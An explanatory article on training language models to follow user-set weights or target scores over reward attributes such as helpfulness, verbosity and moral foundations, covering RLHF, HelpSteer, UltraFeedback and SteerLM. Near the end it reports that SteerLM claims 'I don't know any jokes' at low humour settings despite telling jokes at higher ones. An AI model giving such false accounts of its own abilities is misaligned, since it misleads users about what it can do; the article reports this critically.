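# Steering language models with user-chosen weights over reward attributes

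## One reward for everyone, or weights that each person chooses

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them further so that people like the answers, usually by aiming at a single measure of what a good answer is. But one reader wants a full explanation with its caveats, while another wants two lines. One proposed remedy is to score several properties of an answer separately and let each person set a numerical weight for each property. A single model that responded to those weights could then serve people with different tastes, and perhaps different values.

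### How one score comes to stand for everyone

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and use those choices to train a reward model. This second model, usually adapted from the first, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which works by trial and reward, adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role a policy, meaning a rule for producing answers to prompts. Developers now use RLHF alongside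 other kinds of training, such as practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is still the main method for training style and preferences that are hard to write down.

A reward model's scores predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. Under the commonly used Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 80% when A's score is 1.4 higher. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

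An 80% split in favour of A over B can arise in two ways. Everyone may slightly favour A and pick B through inattention one time in five, or four people in five may always want A while the fifth always wants B. The pooled data look the same in both cases because they don't identify the raters, so the reward model treats a lasting difference between people as random error around a shared taste. Most RLHF methods still assume that raters share one taste, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes.

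Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, the reward model's single score ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives, which is close to fitting the "average" rater but not the same. With two options and raters who know what they want, the option that more raters prefer ranks higher, regardless of how strongly anyone prefers either one.

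One published example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. If, hypothetically, 80% of students each gained 1 point from the omission and 20% each lost 10, the average student would be 1.2 points worse off, but the omission would still win a vote by four to one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents an impossibility result for the general problem: no single reward can align a model with preferences that are diverse enough. In its example, the model follows the majority's preference and ignores the minority's.

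These disagreements would matter less if they were mainly mistakes, but mistakes seem to explain only a minority of them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Excluding ties and faint preferences, raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers sorted small samples of the diverging examples by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in 14% and 24%. In one example where length differed, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the three people who sorted them agreed only moderately, but they would have to be very wrong for error to be the main cause.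 Yet the reward models tested in the paper favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed, even when training had kept every rater's label.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling split ratings and found that training on every label reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Plain averaging did almost as well, reducing toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.242 for keeping every label. These results support taking minority ratings into account. They are weaker support for giving different people different answers, since every method still produced one model with one way of behaving. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly criticizes much of the work on diverse preferences, which can still collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

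### Several scores and a list of weights

The alternative is to keep the scores apart. A reward attribute is a property of an answer, such as helpfulness, brevity or toxicity, with a score of its own. An attribute weight says how much one attribute counts relative to the others, and the full list of weights is the preference vector. By convention no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The simplest way to get back to one number is linear scalarisation, which means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up:

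total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose a model could give any of four answers to a question, each with a score out of 100 for helpfulness and another for brevity. The last three columns show each answer's total under three preference vectors, which list the weight on helpfulness first.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
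| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 64 | 38 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 56.2 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 54.5 | 54 | 53.5 |

A user with weights (0.9, 0.1) should get answer A, which scores 65 to B's 60. A user with weights (0.7, 0.3) should get B, which scores 60 to A's 55. The choice switches at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. A is 10 points more helpful and B is 40 points briefer, so B wins when a point of helpfulness is worth less than four points of brevity. If a developer gave both users the same answer, whether A or B, their totals would add up to 120, compared with 125 when each user's own weights decide. Adding two people's totals is only a rough measure of the gain. One set of scores is enough for both users because they agree on the scores and differ only in how much each attribute matters to them.

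Answer D is not the best choice for anyone, because B scores higher on both attributes. The Pareto front is the set of answers left after removing all such answers. Within this set, no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Here the front consists of A, B and C.

No weights select C, even though it looks like a sensible compromise, more helpful than B and briefer than A. On a graph of the two scores, C lies just inside the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum always scores at least one end of that line higher than C. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mine owner with three possible sites. Two hold one mineral each. The third holds both, in smaller amounts, and the owner prefers it because it goes some way towards satisfying clients with different interests. This preference is reasonable,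 but there may be no weights that express it.

However, *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that linear weights can reach every point on the Pareto front. The two claims are compatible if policies may randomise. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 65 for helpfulness and 40 for brevity, which beats C on both, so C is no longer on the front. But a user who wanted a middling answer still gets either A or B each time. The weights also can't single out this half-and-half mixture, because it is optimal only at (0.8, 0.2), where every other mixture of A and B is equally good.

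Linear weights also cannot put one attribute strictly ahead of another, which matters for safety. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) list these limitations in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, but use linear weights because they are simple to compute with and a person can read them.

The technique comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once. Work on changing weights in that field goes back at least to 2005. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport planner who must balance travel time against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily, so it makes sense to prepare good policies for every price in advance. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed a neural network whose outputs depend on the weights. *A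 Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) then trained a single network to cover every linear preference. Its opening example is a dialogue assistant that trades success against brevity. A network like this, which takes the preference vector as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly, is called a weight-conditioned policy.

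### Three ways to serve people who disagree

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three responses to disagreement, one of which is to give each person a different answer. For example, a model could use any of the three to handle the question "Should I tell my friend that her business plan is bad?"

An Overton-pluralistic model would include all the reasonable answers in its reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public finds acceptable. The reply would mention that candour might save the friend a lot of money, that she may not have asked for a verdict, and that a question about her cash flow might do more good than silence or bluntness. A steerably pluralistic model would answer from a value or perspective that someone has chosen for it. It would advise telling her this week if candour comes first,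 or starting with what works in the plan and letting her find the flaw herself if kindness does. A distributionally pluralistic model would match the spread of views in a population. If 70% of people would tell the friend, it would advise telling her in 70% of its replies and advise silence in the rest.

All three have drawbacks, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. For the Overton kind, somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice makes fringe views look as credible as sound ones. The distributional kind needs a target population, which a general assistant doesn't obviously have, and it repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It suits simulated surveys better than advice, since the person with the friend would get an answer picked at random. The steerable kind also needs somebody to decide which attributes users can steer, and broad labels such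 as a nationality or a political school can hide differences among the people they are meant to represent.

User-chosen weights are a form of steerable pluralism. Formally, a model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a prompt and any attribute from the set, its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. An attribute can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and a preference vector can take its place. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, classify personalisation in general as steerable pluralism and warn that it could produce echo chambers. The warning applies to user-chosen weights, because a user who sets candour at 0.9 may never see the case for tact, which the Overton model would have included unasked.

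Some of the reasons that Sorensen and colleagues give for pluralism are practical. People with different uses and values need to customise an assistant within its guardrails, so developers need to know what it can be customised to. One model now does many kinds of work for many kinds of people, and its performance on a single averaged objective is a poor measure of how well it serves any of them. Averaging also discards the information in the variation among raters. Other reasons are moral and political. Many societies regard accepting competing values as good in itself. Exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same system.

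The customisation reason favours weights quite directly, but the deliberation reason, if anything, favours the Overton model. Sorensen and colleagues also raise an objection in principle. Many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values also believe that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no rate of exchange exists between them, and a preference vector is a list of exchange rates. The objection has little force when the trade is between helpfulness and brevity, since people make that trade whenever they skim, but it is harder to dismiss when the trade is between candour and kindness.

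### Numbers instead of words

People can already steer a model by typing "be brief". This takes almost no effort and needs no special training, so user-chosen weights are worth adding only if they do something that written instructions can't.

One candidate is finer control over degree. Words offer only a few levels, such as "brief", "very brief" and "extremely brief", whereas a weight can move from 0.30 to 0.35. But a small change in the weight doesn't always produce a small change in the answer. In the table above, every helpfulness weight over 0.8 leads to answer A, so a user who moved from 0.95 to 0.85 would see no change.

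Numbers also make the trade-off explicit. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on brevity, a point of helpfulness is worth two and a third points of brevity. A user who writes "be brief" doesn't specify what to give up for brevity. Users can decide that the ratio is wrong, and a company that builds a product on the model could publish it.

Weights are also more repeatable than written instructions. A user can apply the same vector to every prompt over time, while the meaning of "brief" changes between a recipe and a question about a lease. People often want that change, and in those cases words work better because a fixed vector doesn't adjust to context.

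Precise control requires somebody to supply the numbers. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Some methods, such as SteerLM, avoid weights and let the user request target scores, such as helpfulness 9 and humour 2. The numbers are also useless if they don't affect the model's behaviour. De las Heras Molins and colleagues show that an agent can do well on the field's standard measures while hardly responding to the weights.

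## Which attributes can be weighted, and whether they are values

A user can weight only attributes that someone has already defined and scored across many answers. Most attributes in use come from a few public datasets and describe how good, long or difficult an answer is. Researchers have also tried moral attributes, with weaker results so far.

### Where the attributes and their scores come from

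Open Assistant, an open-source chatbot project, produced one of the early public sets of attribute scores. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part and supplied 461,292 ratings of messages in 35 languages. They rated quality, creativity, humour, helpfulness, violence and rudeness on five-point scales, and ticked boxes for problems such as hate speech. The volunteers were not a representative sample. Among the 270 people who answered a survey, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26, and a small number of very active users contributed a large share of the data.

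NVIDIA tried the Open Assistant scores with SteerLM, its method for requesting attribute levels from a model. Some of the answers were wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or wordy. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore chose new attributes that matched those problems. They argued that creativity and humour help with a story but not with classifying text, and can be a nuisance in formal business writing. About 200 contractors in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes.

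Helpfulness is how fully the answer gives users what they wanted. Correctness covers omissions as well as errors. Coherence means the answer is clear and doesn't contradict itself. Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the professional language of a lawyer or a scientist. Verbosity depends on the question as well as the length, so "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while "yes" followed by reasons is verbose.

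The same answer can score very differently on different attributes. In one example from the raters' instructions, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the answer merely repeats the passage's opening sentence. It scores 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Across the dataset, though, the other four attributes together account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness, so they cover most of what these raters meant by helpfulness.

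*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human raters with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (admitting uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of each score level, showed it all four answers at once and required a reason for every score.

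As a check, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another about 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is reassuring about GPT-4's overall judgments, but it doesn't test the scores for honesty or any other single attribute, because the students only said which answer they preferred. The HelpSteer team found GPT-4's scores hard to trust for similar reasons, and also worried that OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models.

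### A reward model with several outputs

These scores belong to answers that somebody, or GPT-4, has already read. Scoring a new answer takes a reward model, and the usual design changes very little from the single-score kind. A language model reads the prompt and the answer and represents them internally as a long list of numbers, h. A final layer turns h into one score per attribute:

sₖ = aₖ · h + bₖ

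Here aₖ is a list of coefficients for attribute k, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and bₖ is a constant. Training adjusts the coefficients, and usually the underlying language model as well, to reduce the squared difference between each predicted score and the rater's score. If the raters gave an answer 4 for helpfulness, a prediction of 3 has a squared error of 1, and a prediction of 2 has a squared error of 4. This is ordinary regression, so the model is called a regression reward model.

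A regression model predicts scores on a fixed scale, so a 4 for verbosity should mean the same thing on every prompt. A Bradley–Terry model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to that prompt would leave its predictions unchanged. A 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a 2 on another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) add in *HelpSteer2* that predicting verbosity separately helps the model avoid mistaking length for quality.

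Attributes scored on the same 0-to-4 scale can have unequal influence even when a user weights them equally. In HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with 0.76 for verbosity. If a user weights the two equally, helpfulness will more often determine which answer scores higher, because answers differ more on it. A developer can rescale the scores, but the equal weights then apply to scores adjusted in a step that users never see.

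Developers can also set fixed weights for the same scores, giving users no control. For some of its training, NVIDIA added up 0.65 × helpfulness, 0.8 × correctness and 0.45 × coherence, and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. It chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

Most of the effort in adding attributes goes into labelling the data, and the training itself takes little computation. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which scores 19 attributes from eight datasets. Training it meant saving the unchanged language model's activations for each answer and fitting only a final layer to them. Fitting that layer needs only an ordinary CPU.

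### Whether raters agree, and which scores move together

User-chosen weights work only if people agree on the scores. If two people disagree about whether an answer is helpful, no weight on helpfulness will satisfy both.

HelpSteer2 is good for testing this because at least three people rated each of its 21,362 answers. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. This version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The last two columns show how closely each attribute tracks helpfulness in the two datasets, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

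| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

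Agreement rose for several reasons. NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the instructions for awkward cases, removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, kept only the three closest ratings where an answer had five, and discarded the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. About half of all the ratings collected never reached the final dataset. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others probably reflected honest disagreement. Wang and colleagues accept that differences can come from taste, which is partly why they tolerated gaps of up to two points. Removing either kind of rating should raise kappa, so 0.79 fairly describes agreement in the data that trains the reward model but overstates how far people agree.

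The low kappa for coherence overstates how much the raters disagreed. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa falls when ratings vary little. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, two raters typically differ by less than a point on coherence, about as much as on helpfulness.

The correlations are a bigger obstacle to steering. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so they are nearly the same attribute. Predicting an answer's helpfulness from its correctness typically gives an error of only about 0.4 of a point. If one user gave helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and correctness 0.2, and another did the reverse, their total scores would have a correlation of about 0.98. They would rank answers in almost the same order and mostly get the same ones. If verbosity replaced correctness, with both attributes' scores put on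 a common scale, the correlation between the users' totals would be about 0.52 and their answers would often differ.

Part of the reason is that a wrong answer is seldom much use, and part is the data. Some answers are helpful but inaccurate, such as a crude rule of thumb that works well enough. If the dataset has few of them, the reward model has little to learn from, and its scores for such answers are close to guesses. A user who requests high helpfulness and low correctness is then asking for a combination that was rare in the training data. The HelpSteer2 paper acknowledges that models may handle rarer combinations of attributes badly.

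But correlations can change with the data. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.256 to 0.060 between the two datasets, as NVIDIA switched to stronger models and more conversational prompts. A developer who wanted two attributes to vary independently could collect more answers that score high on one and low on the other.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested what such correlations do to steering. They paired helpfulness with one other attribute at a time and trained a separate model at each of several weights. They also counted how often the two attributes favoured different answers in the data. In HelpSteer, correctness conflicted with helpfulness in only 2.7% of answer pairs and coherence in 6.7%. Training improved helpfulness and the other attribute at every weight, so users have no trade-off to decide in these cases. Concision conflicted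 with helpfulness in 77% of answer pairs, and no weight improved both when the models were trained on full-length examples. A low weight on helpfulness made answers more concise, and a high weight made them more helpful.

The results on UltraFeedback were different. Its attributes conflicted in fewer than one pair in five, yet every model scored worse on the second attribute. The models had started producing long, repetitive answers, up to about 970 words, and when the researchers suppressed the repetition, scores on both attributes rose. The apparent conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness therefore seems to have come largely from the reward model giving repetitive answers low scores. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it is worth checking answer lengths before inferring a trade-off from reward scores.

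In the HelpSteer data, verbosity and complexity can be varied the most. People also obviously want different things on these two attributes, whereas hardly anybody wants a less correct answer. But a preference for short answers in plain words is a matter of style, so the case for serving people with different values has to rest on other kinds of attributes.

### Scoring answers on moral attributes

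In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried six attributes: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The list comes from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral judgments. Their method chooses among existing answers according to a profile of how much of each attribute the user wants.

The material came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions from the web forum Reddit with chatbot replies. Three crowd workers had annotated each reply with a rule of thumb, such as "It's good to talk to your spouse about problems", and noted which of the six foundations the rule involved and whether the reply agreed with the rule. Adams and colleagues turned each annotation into +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 if the foundation was irrelevant or the reply neutral. They added up the three scores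 and rescaled the sum to between 0 and 1, which gives seven possible levels. Opposite annotations cancel out, which Adams and colleagues count as an advantage. But a reply that two workers scored in opposite ways can then get the same 0.5 as a reply that has nothing to do with care.

A language model scores candidate replies on one attribute at a time. It is given the attribute's definition and five similar questions with their scores filled in. It then sees all the candidate replies together and writes a sentence of reasoning and a score from 0 to 100 for each. In the worked example, the question is whether it is better to break up amicably or to burn all your bridges, and the amicable reply gets 83 for care while the other gets 0. The paper's name for this method is few-shot comparative regression, because the model sees a few examples, compares the replies side by side, and outputs a number.

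The program then picks the reply whose scores lie closest to the user's target profile. It measures closeness as Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared gaps:

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … + (sₙ − tₙ)²]

where s is a reply's score and t the target. These targets are levels and not weights. In the earlier table of four answers, no weights on helpfulness and brevity could select the compromise, answer C, with its scores of 64 and 38. A target of 65 and 40 selects it easily, at a distance of 2.2, against 20.6 for both A and B. But a target can also select a plainly worse answer. A user who asked for 55 and 50 would get answer D, although B beats it on both attributes, because the formula treats overshooting as an error. Adams and colleagues leave targets with unequal weights to future work.

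For comparison, they ran the same method on HelpSteer2's five attributes and tested several alternatives. Across the range of targets, a plain model with no target and a conventional reward model both did about as well as picking at random. Kaleido, a model built to judge whether a statement supports or opposes a given value, did slightly better. The most natural alternative was to describe the target in words and ask the model to choose. The table shows how often that approach and the scoring method picked the reply that the human labels put closest to the target. Guessing between the two replies would be right half the time.

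| Benchmark | Model | Target described in words | Scoring and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Scoring beat description every time, and it was less prone to favour replies that rate highly on everything. On the moral attributes, though, users could not rely much on a result of 58.9%. Current models would presumably do better than these old ones. But going from 3 to 70 billion parameters added nine points on quality and style and less than one on morals, which suggests that the labels are part of the problem. Three crowd workers may be too few to judge reliably how much a reply about a break-up reflects sanctity. The researchers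 also generated the targets from the possible score levels instead of having users choose them.

The method is also slow. Even its faster form took 131 seconds per moral question on one graphics processor, compared with about 8 seconds for the description in words. But the scores can be reused, so serving a second user with a different target takes almost no extra time.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) come closer to true weights on moral attributes. They let a user divide a total weight of 1 between utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They look for a direction in the model's internal activity associated with each theory. As the model writes, they change that activity just enough to make the balance between the two directions match the weights. They report that the measured balance reliably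 follows the requested one on everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

One of their main measures is the probability that the model continues the words "From a" with "utilitarian" or with "deontological". This measures which theory's name the model outputs, which could change while its advice stays much the same. The researchers also had people evaluate the outputs, with supportive results.

Single moral attributes respond quite predictably to steering. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 14 models towards or away from one moral foundation at a time and gave them a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score changed roughly linearly with the strength of the steering. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) covers 32 values from four frameworks, including rights and duties, and tests whether models can express a value at four intensities,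 from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". Adjusting one value is easier than matching six target levels at once, and in experiments by Adams and colleagues, accuracy was higher when the target had fewer attributes.

### Three objections to treating values as weights

A standard argument supports the objection that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no exchange rate between them. Suppose that a blunt letter to the friend with the bad business plan seems neither better nor worse than a gentle one. If the two were exactly equal, then slightly improving the blunt letter, by making one criticism more precise, would make it better than the gentle one. To many people it still doesn't seem better, which suggests that the two were never equal and that no common scale measures both. A weighted sum can't represent this, because any increase in one score breaks a tie. With equal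 weights, a letter scoring 8 for candour and 3 for kindness ties with one scoring 3 and 8, but raising the first letter's candour score to 8.1 puts it ahead.

The fact that people often choose between candour and kindness doesn't show that they have a fixed rate of exchange between the two. Someone can send a blunt letter today and a gentle one next month without having changed their mind about anything. A better defence of weights is that they needn't be claims about what the values are worth. A weight can be an instruction to favour one value over the other, and a user can find a setting useful without believing that kindness is worth 0.43 of candour. But then the numbers are only a control setting and don't show the person's real trade-offs.

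Target levels don't avoid the difficulty, because the distance formula treats missing the target by 0.1 on care as just as bad as missing it by 0.1 on authority, an exchange rate the user never chose. Mixing whole moral theories is even stranger. A strict deontologist holds that a promise binds even when breaking it would do more good. With weights of 0.7 on consequences and 0.3 on duty, breaking the promise scores higher once the benefits are large enough. Some people hold that moderate view, but it contradicts the strict one rather than giving it partial weight. For duties that people regard as absolute, the objection seems correct.

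A broad attribute may also fail to distinguish between the views it covers. Adams and colleagues gave their model a definition of fairness that includes treating people fairly and not taking advantage of them. A user who thinks fairness means equal shares and one who thinks it means reward in proportion to effort would both ask for a high score and get the same reply. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies several steerable methods as defining a perspective without specifying the people it is supposed to represent.

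Defenders of numerical profiles can answer that group labels flatten people's values more. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) trained models to give the most common answer of a named group, such as American liberals, to survey questions. The best model was right 72.3% of the time. But if 55% of a group gave one answer and 45% another, a perfect score would require the model to ignore the 45%. Numerical profiles at least allow two liberals to differ. Developers can also reduce the flattening, though not end it, by splitting attributes, for example fairness into equality and proportionality. However, every split needs new annotations, and the new attributes may overlap so much that changing their weights separately has little effect.

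Whoever writes the list of attributes decides which disagreements users can express. HelpSteer has no attribute for humour because its makers judged humour inessential to a helpful answer, so users can't ask for it through the five attributes. The scales are also slanted. In the definitions that Adams and colleagues used, a high score for authority means respect and a low score means "subversion", so a person who thinks that authority should have to justify itself can express this only by asking for something that sounds like a vice. The HelpSteer team also warns that ideas of helpfulness may differ outside the United States, where all its raters lived.

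The obvious remedy is a longer list. *VISPA* (2026) names 31 values, including Ubuntu and Confucianism as moral theories, and face, karma, honour and spirituality, which its makers took from outside the Western traditions that dominate such lists. This helps someone who cares about face, but a small group of researchers still chose the values. Letting users write their own attributes would go further. The scoring method of Adams and colleagues can in principle handle any attribute without retraining, given a definition and some scored examples. But few users will want to score examples, and a model could follow the definition of "honour" and still misinterpret what the user meant. Developers may also deliberately leave an attribute off the list for safety. Ordinary written instructions don't depend on a list, so they remain the easier way to ask for a value that nobody thought to include.

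## Asking for attribute scores: SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context

The simplest way to give a language model attribute scores is to write them in its prompt, but the model needs training before the 9 in "humour 9" has a definite meaning. SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context both score existing answers, then train the model to produce each answer given its prompt and scores. After training, users can put the scores they want in the prompt.

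### SteerLM's four steps

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed SteerLM as an easier alternative to RLHF. RLHF is slow and hard to get right, partly because the model has to generate answers throughout training. SteerLM needs only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the words of answers it is given.

The first step is to train an attribute prediction model. This is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and writes out the answer's scores as text:

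quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0

The scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, converted from volunteers' ratings in the Open Assistant dataset. Dong and colleagues kept seven of the dataset's 13 labels, including toxicity and violence, which a user could raise. They dropped others, such as hate speech and personal information, because they always wanted those at zero.

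In the second step, this model rescores Open Assistant's 48,800 conversations and adds scores to 348,600 more from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records only which of two answers people preferred. Volunteers had already rated the Open Assistant answers, but some volunteers are stricter than others, and a single model applies one standard throughout.

The third step is the fine-tuning itself, which minimises this loss, averaged over the examples:

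L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, v is the list of scores and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each next token in the answer. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula without v.

Adding v lets the model learn from bad answers. Suppose the training data includes a question about the capital of Australia, answered "Sydney" and given a quality score of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to say Sydney. With the score attached, the model learns that Sydney is the kind of answer that gets a 1, and a user who requests quality 9 should still get Canberra.

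In the fourth step, the model trains on its own answers. The researchers list every combination of scores in the training data where quality is 9, draw from the list at random, and have the model answer the training prompts with those scores requested. The attribute prediction model scores the answers, and the language model trains on them with the scores they received. If a request for humour 9 produces a joke that scores 4, the model trains on it as an example of humour 4.

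### How well SteerLM worked

Dong and colleagues trained a model with 43 billion parameters and tested it on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts for tasks such as writing essays, making estimates and coding. They requested scores of 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and SteerLM's total was 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's.

Twelve volunteers with university educations and coding backgrounds also ranked the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers converted the rankings into Elo ratings, the points system used in chess. SteerLM's rating was 1040 (95% interval 951 to 1126) and ChatGPT-3.5's was 981 (897 to 1070), which corresponds to SteerLM winning about 59% of comparisons. With so few prompts, the intervals overlap widely, so the human test doesn't establish that SteerLM was better. GPT-4 may also have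 marked SteerLM higher because its answers were longer, averaging 1,906 characters against ChatGPT-3.5's 1,193.

The researchers also built the method up one piece at a time and repeated the GPT-4 test at each stage.

| Training, with each row adding to the one before | Share of ChatGPT-3.5's total |
|---|---|
| All Open Assistant answers, without scores | 79.7% |
| Human scores added to the prompts | 96.2% |
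| Extra training on the 3,400 answers with the highest quality | 98.1% |
| Predicted scores in place of human scores | 102.7% |
| HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| Second round on the model's own answers | 104.2% |

Adding scores to the prompts accounts for 16.5 of the 24.5 points gained. The second round, the most elaborate step, adds half a point. Such a small gain could easily disappear with a different set of 80 prompts.

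All of these results concern quality at a single setting. They show that the scores help a model separate good answers from bad ones, which is useful even if users never change them. They don't show whether users can steer the model, which Dong and colleagues tested on only two attributes.

For toxicity, they took the 100 opening messages that had drawn the most inappropriate replies in conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. They requested replies at four levels of toxicity and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a widely used classifier.

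| Requested toxicity | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The measured score rises with each increase in the requested score, so the model responds to the number. But going from the lowest setting to the highest raises the average by only 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, and more than half of that increase comes between settings 0 and 3. Researchers often count a text as toxic only above 0.5. An increase of 0.04 could mean that every reply became very slightly ruder, or that about four replies in 100 went from harmless to vile, and we can't tell which from the averages. A small range may be welcome for toxicity, and Dong and colleagues themselves suggest withholding some attributes from most users. But it is weak evidence of fine control over a model.

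The humour test used two prompts. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave a plain list of activities at humour 0 to 3. At 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed at a reasonable hour, and at 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" When asked to tell a joke, it told one at humour 9, but at 6 or below it replied "I don't know any jokes". Dong and colleagues suggest that this reply would suit a formal chatbot. But the reply is false, since the same model tells a joke at humour 9, and it doesn't help a user who wants a mild joke.

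### Requests that no answer can meet

If a user requests a joke that scores 9 for helpfulness and 0 for humour, the model can't deliver it. Such jokes hardly exist, because a joke is helpful mostly by being funny.

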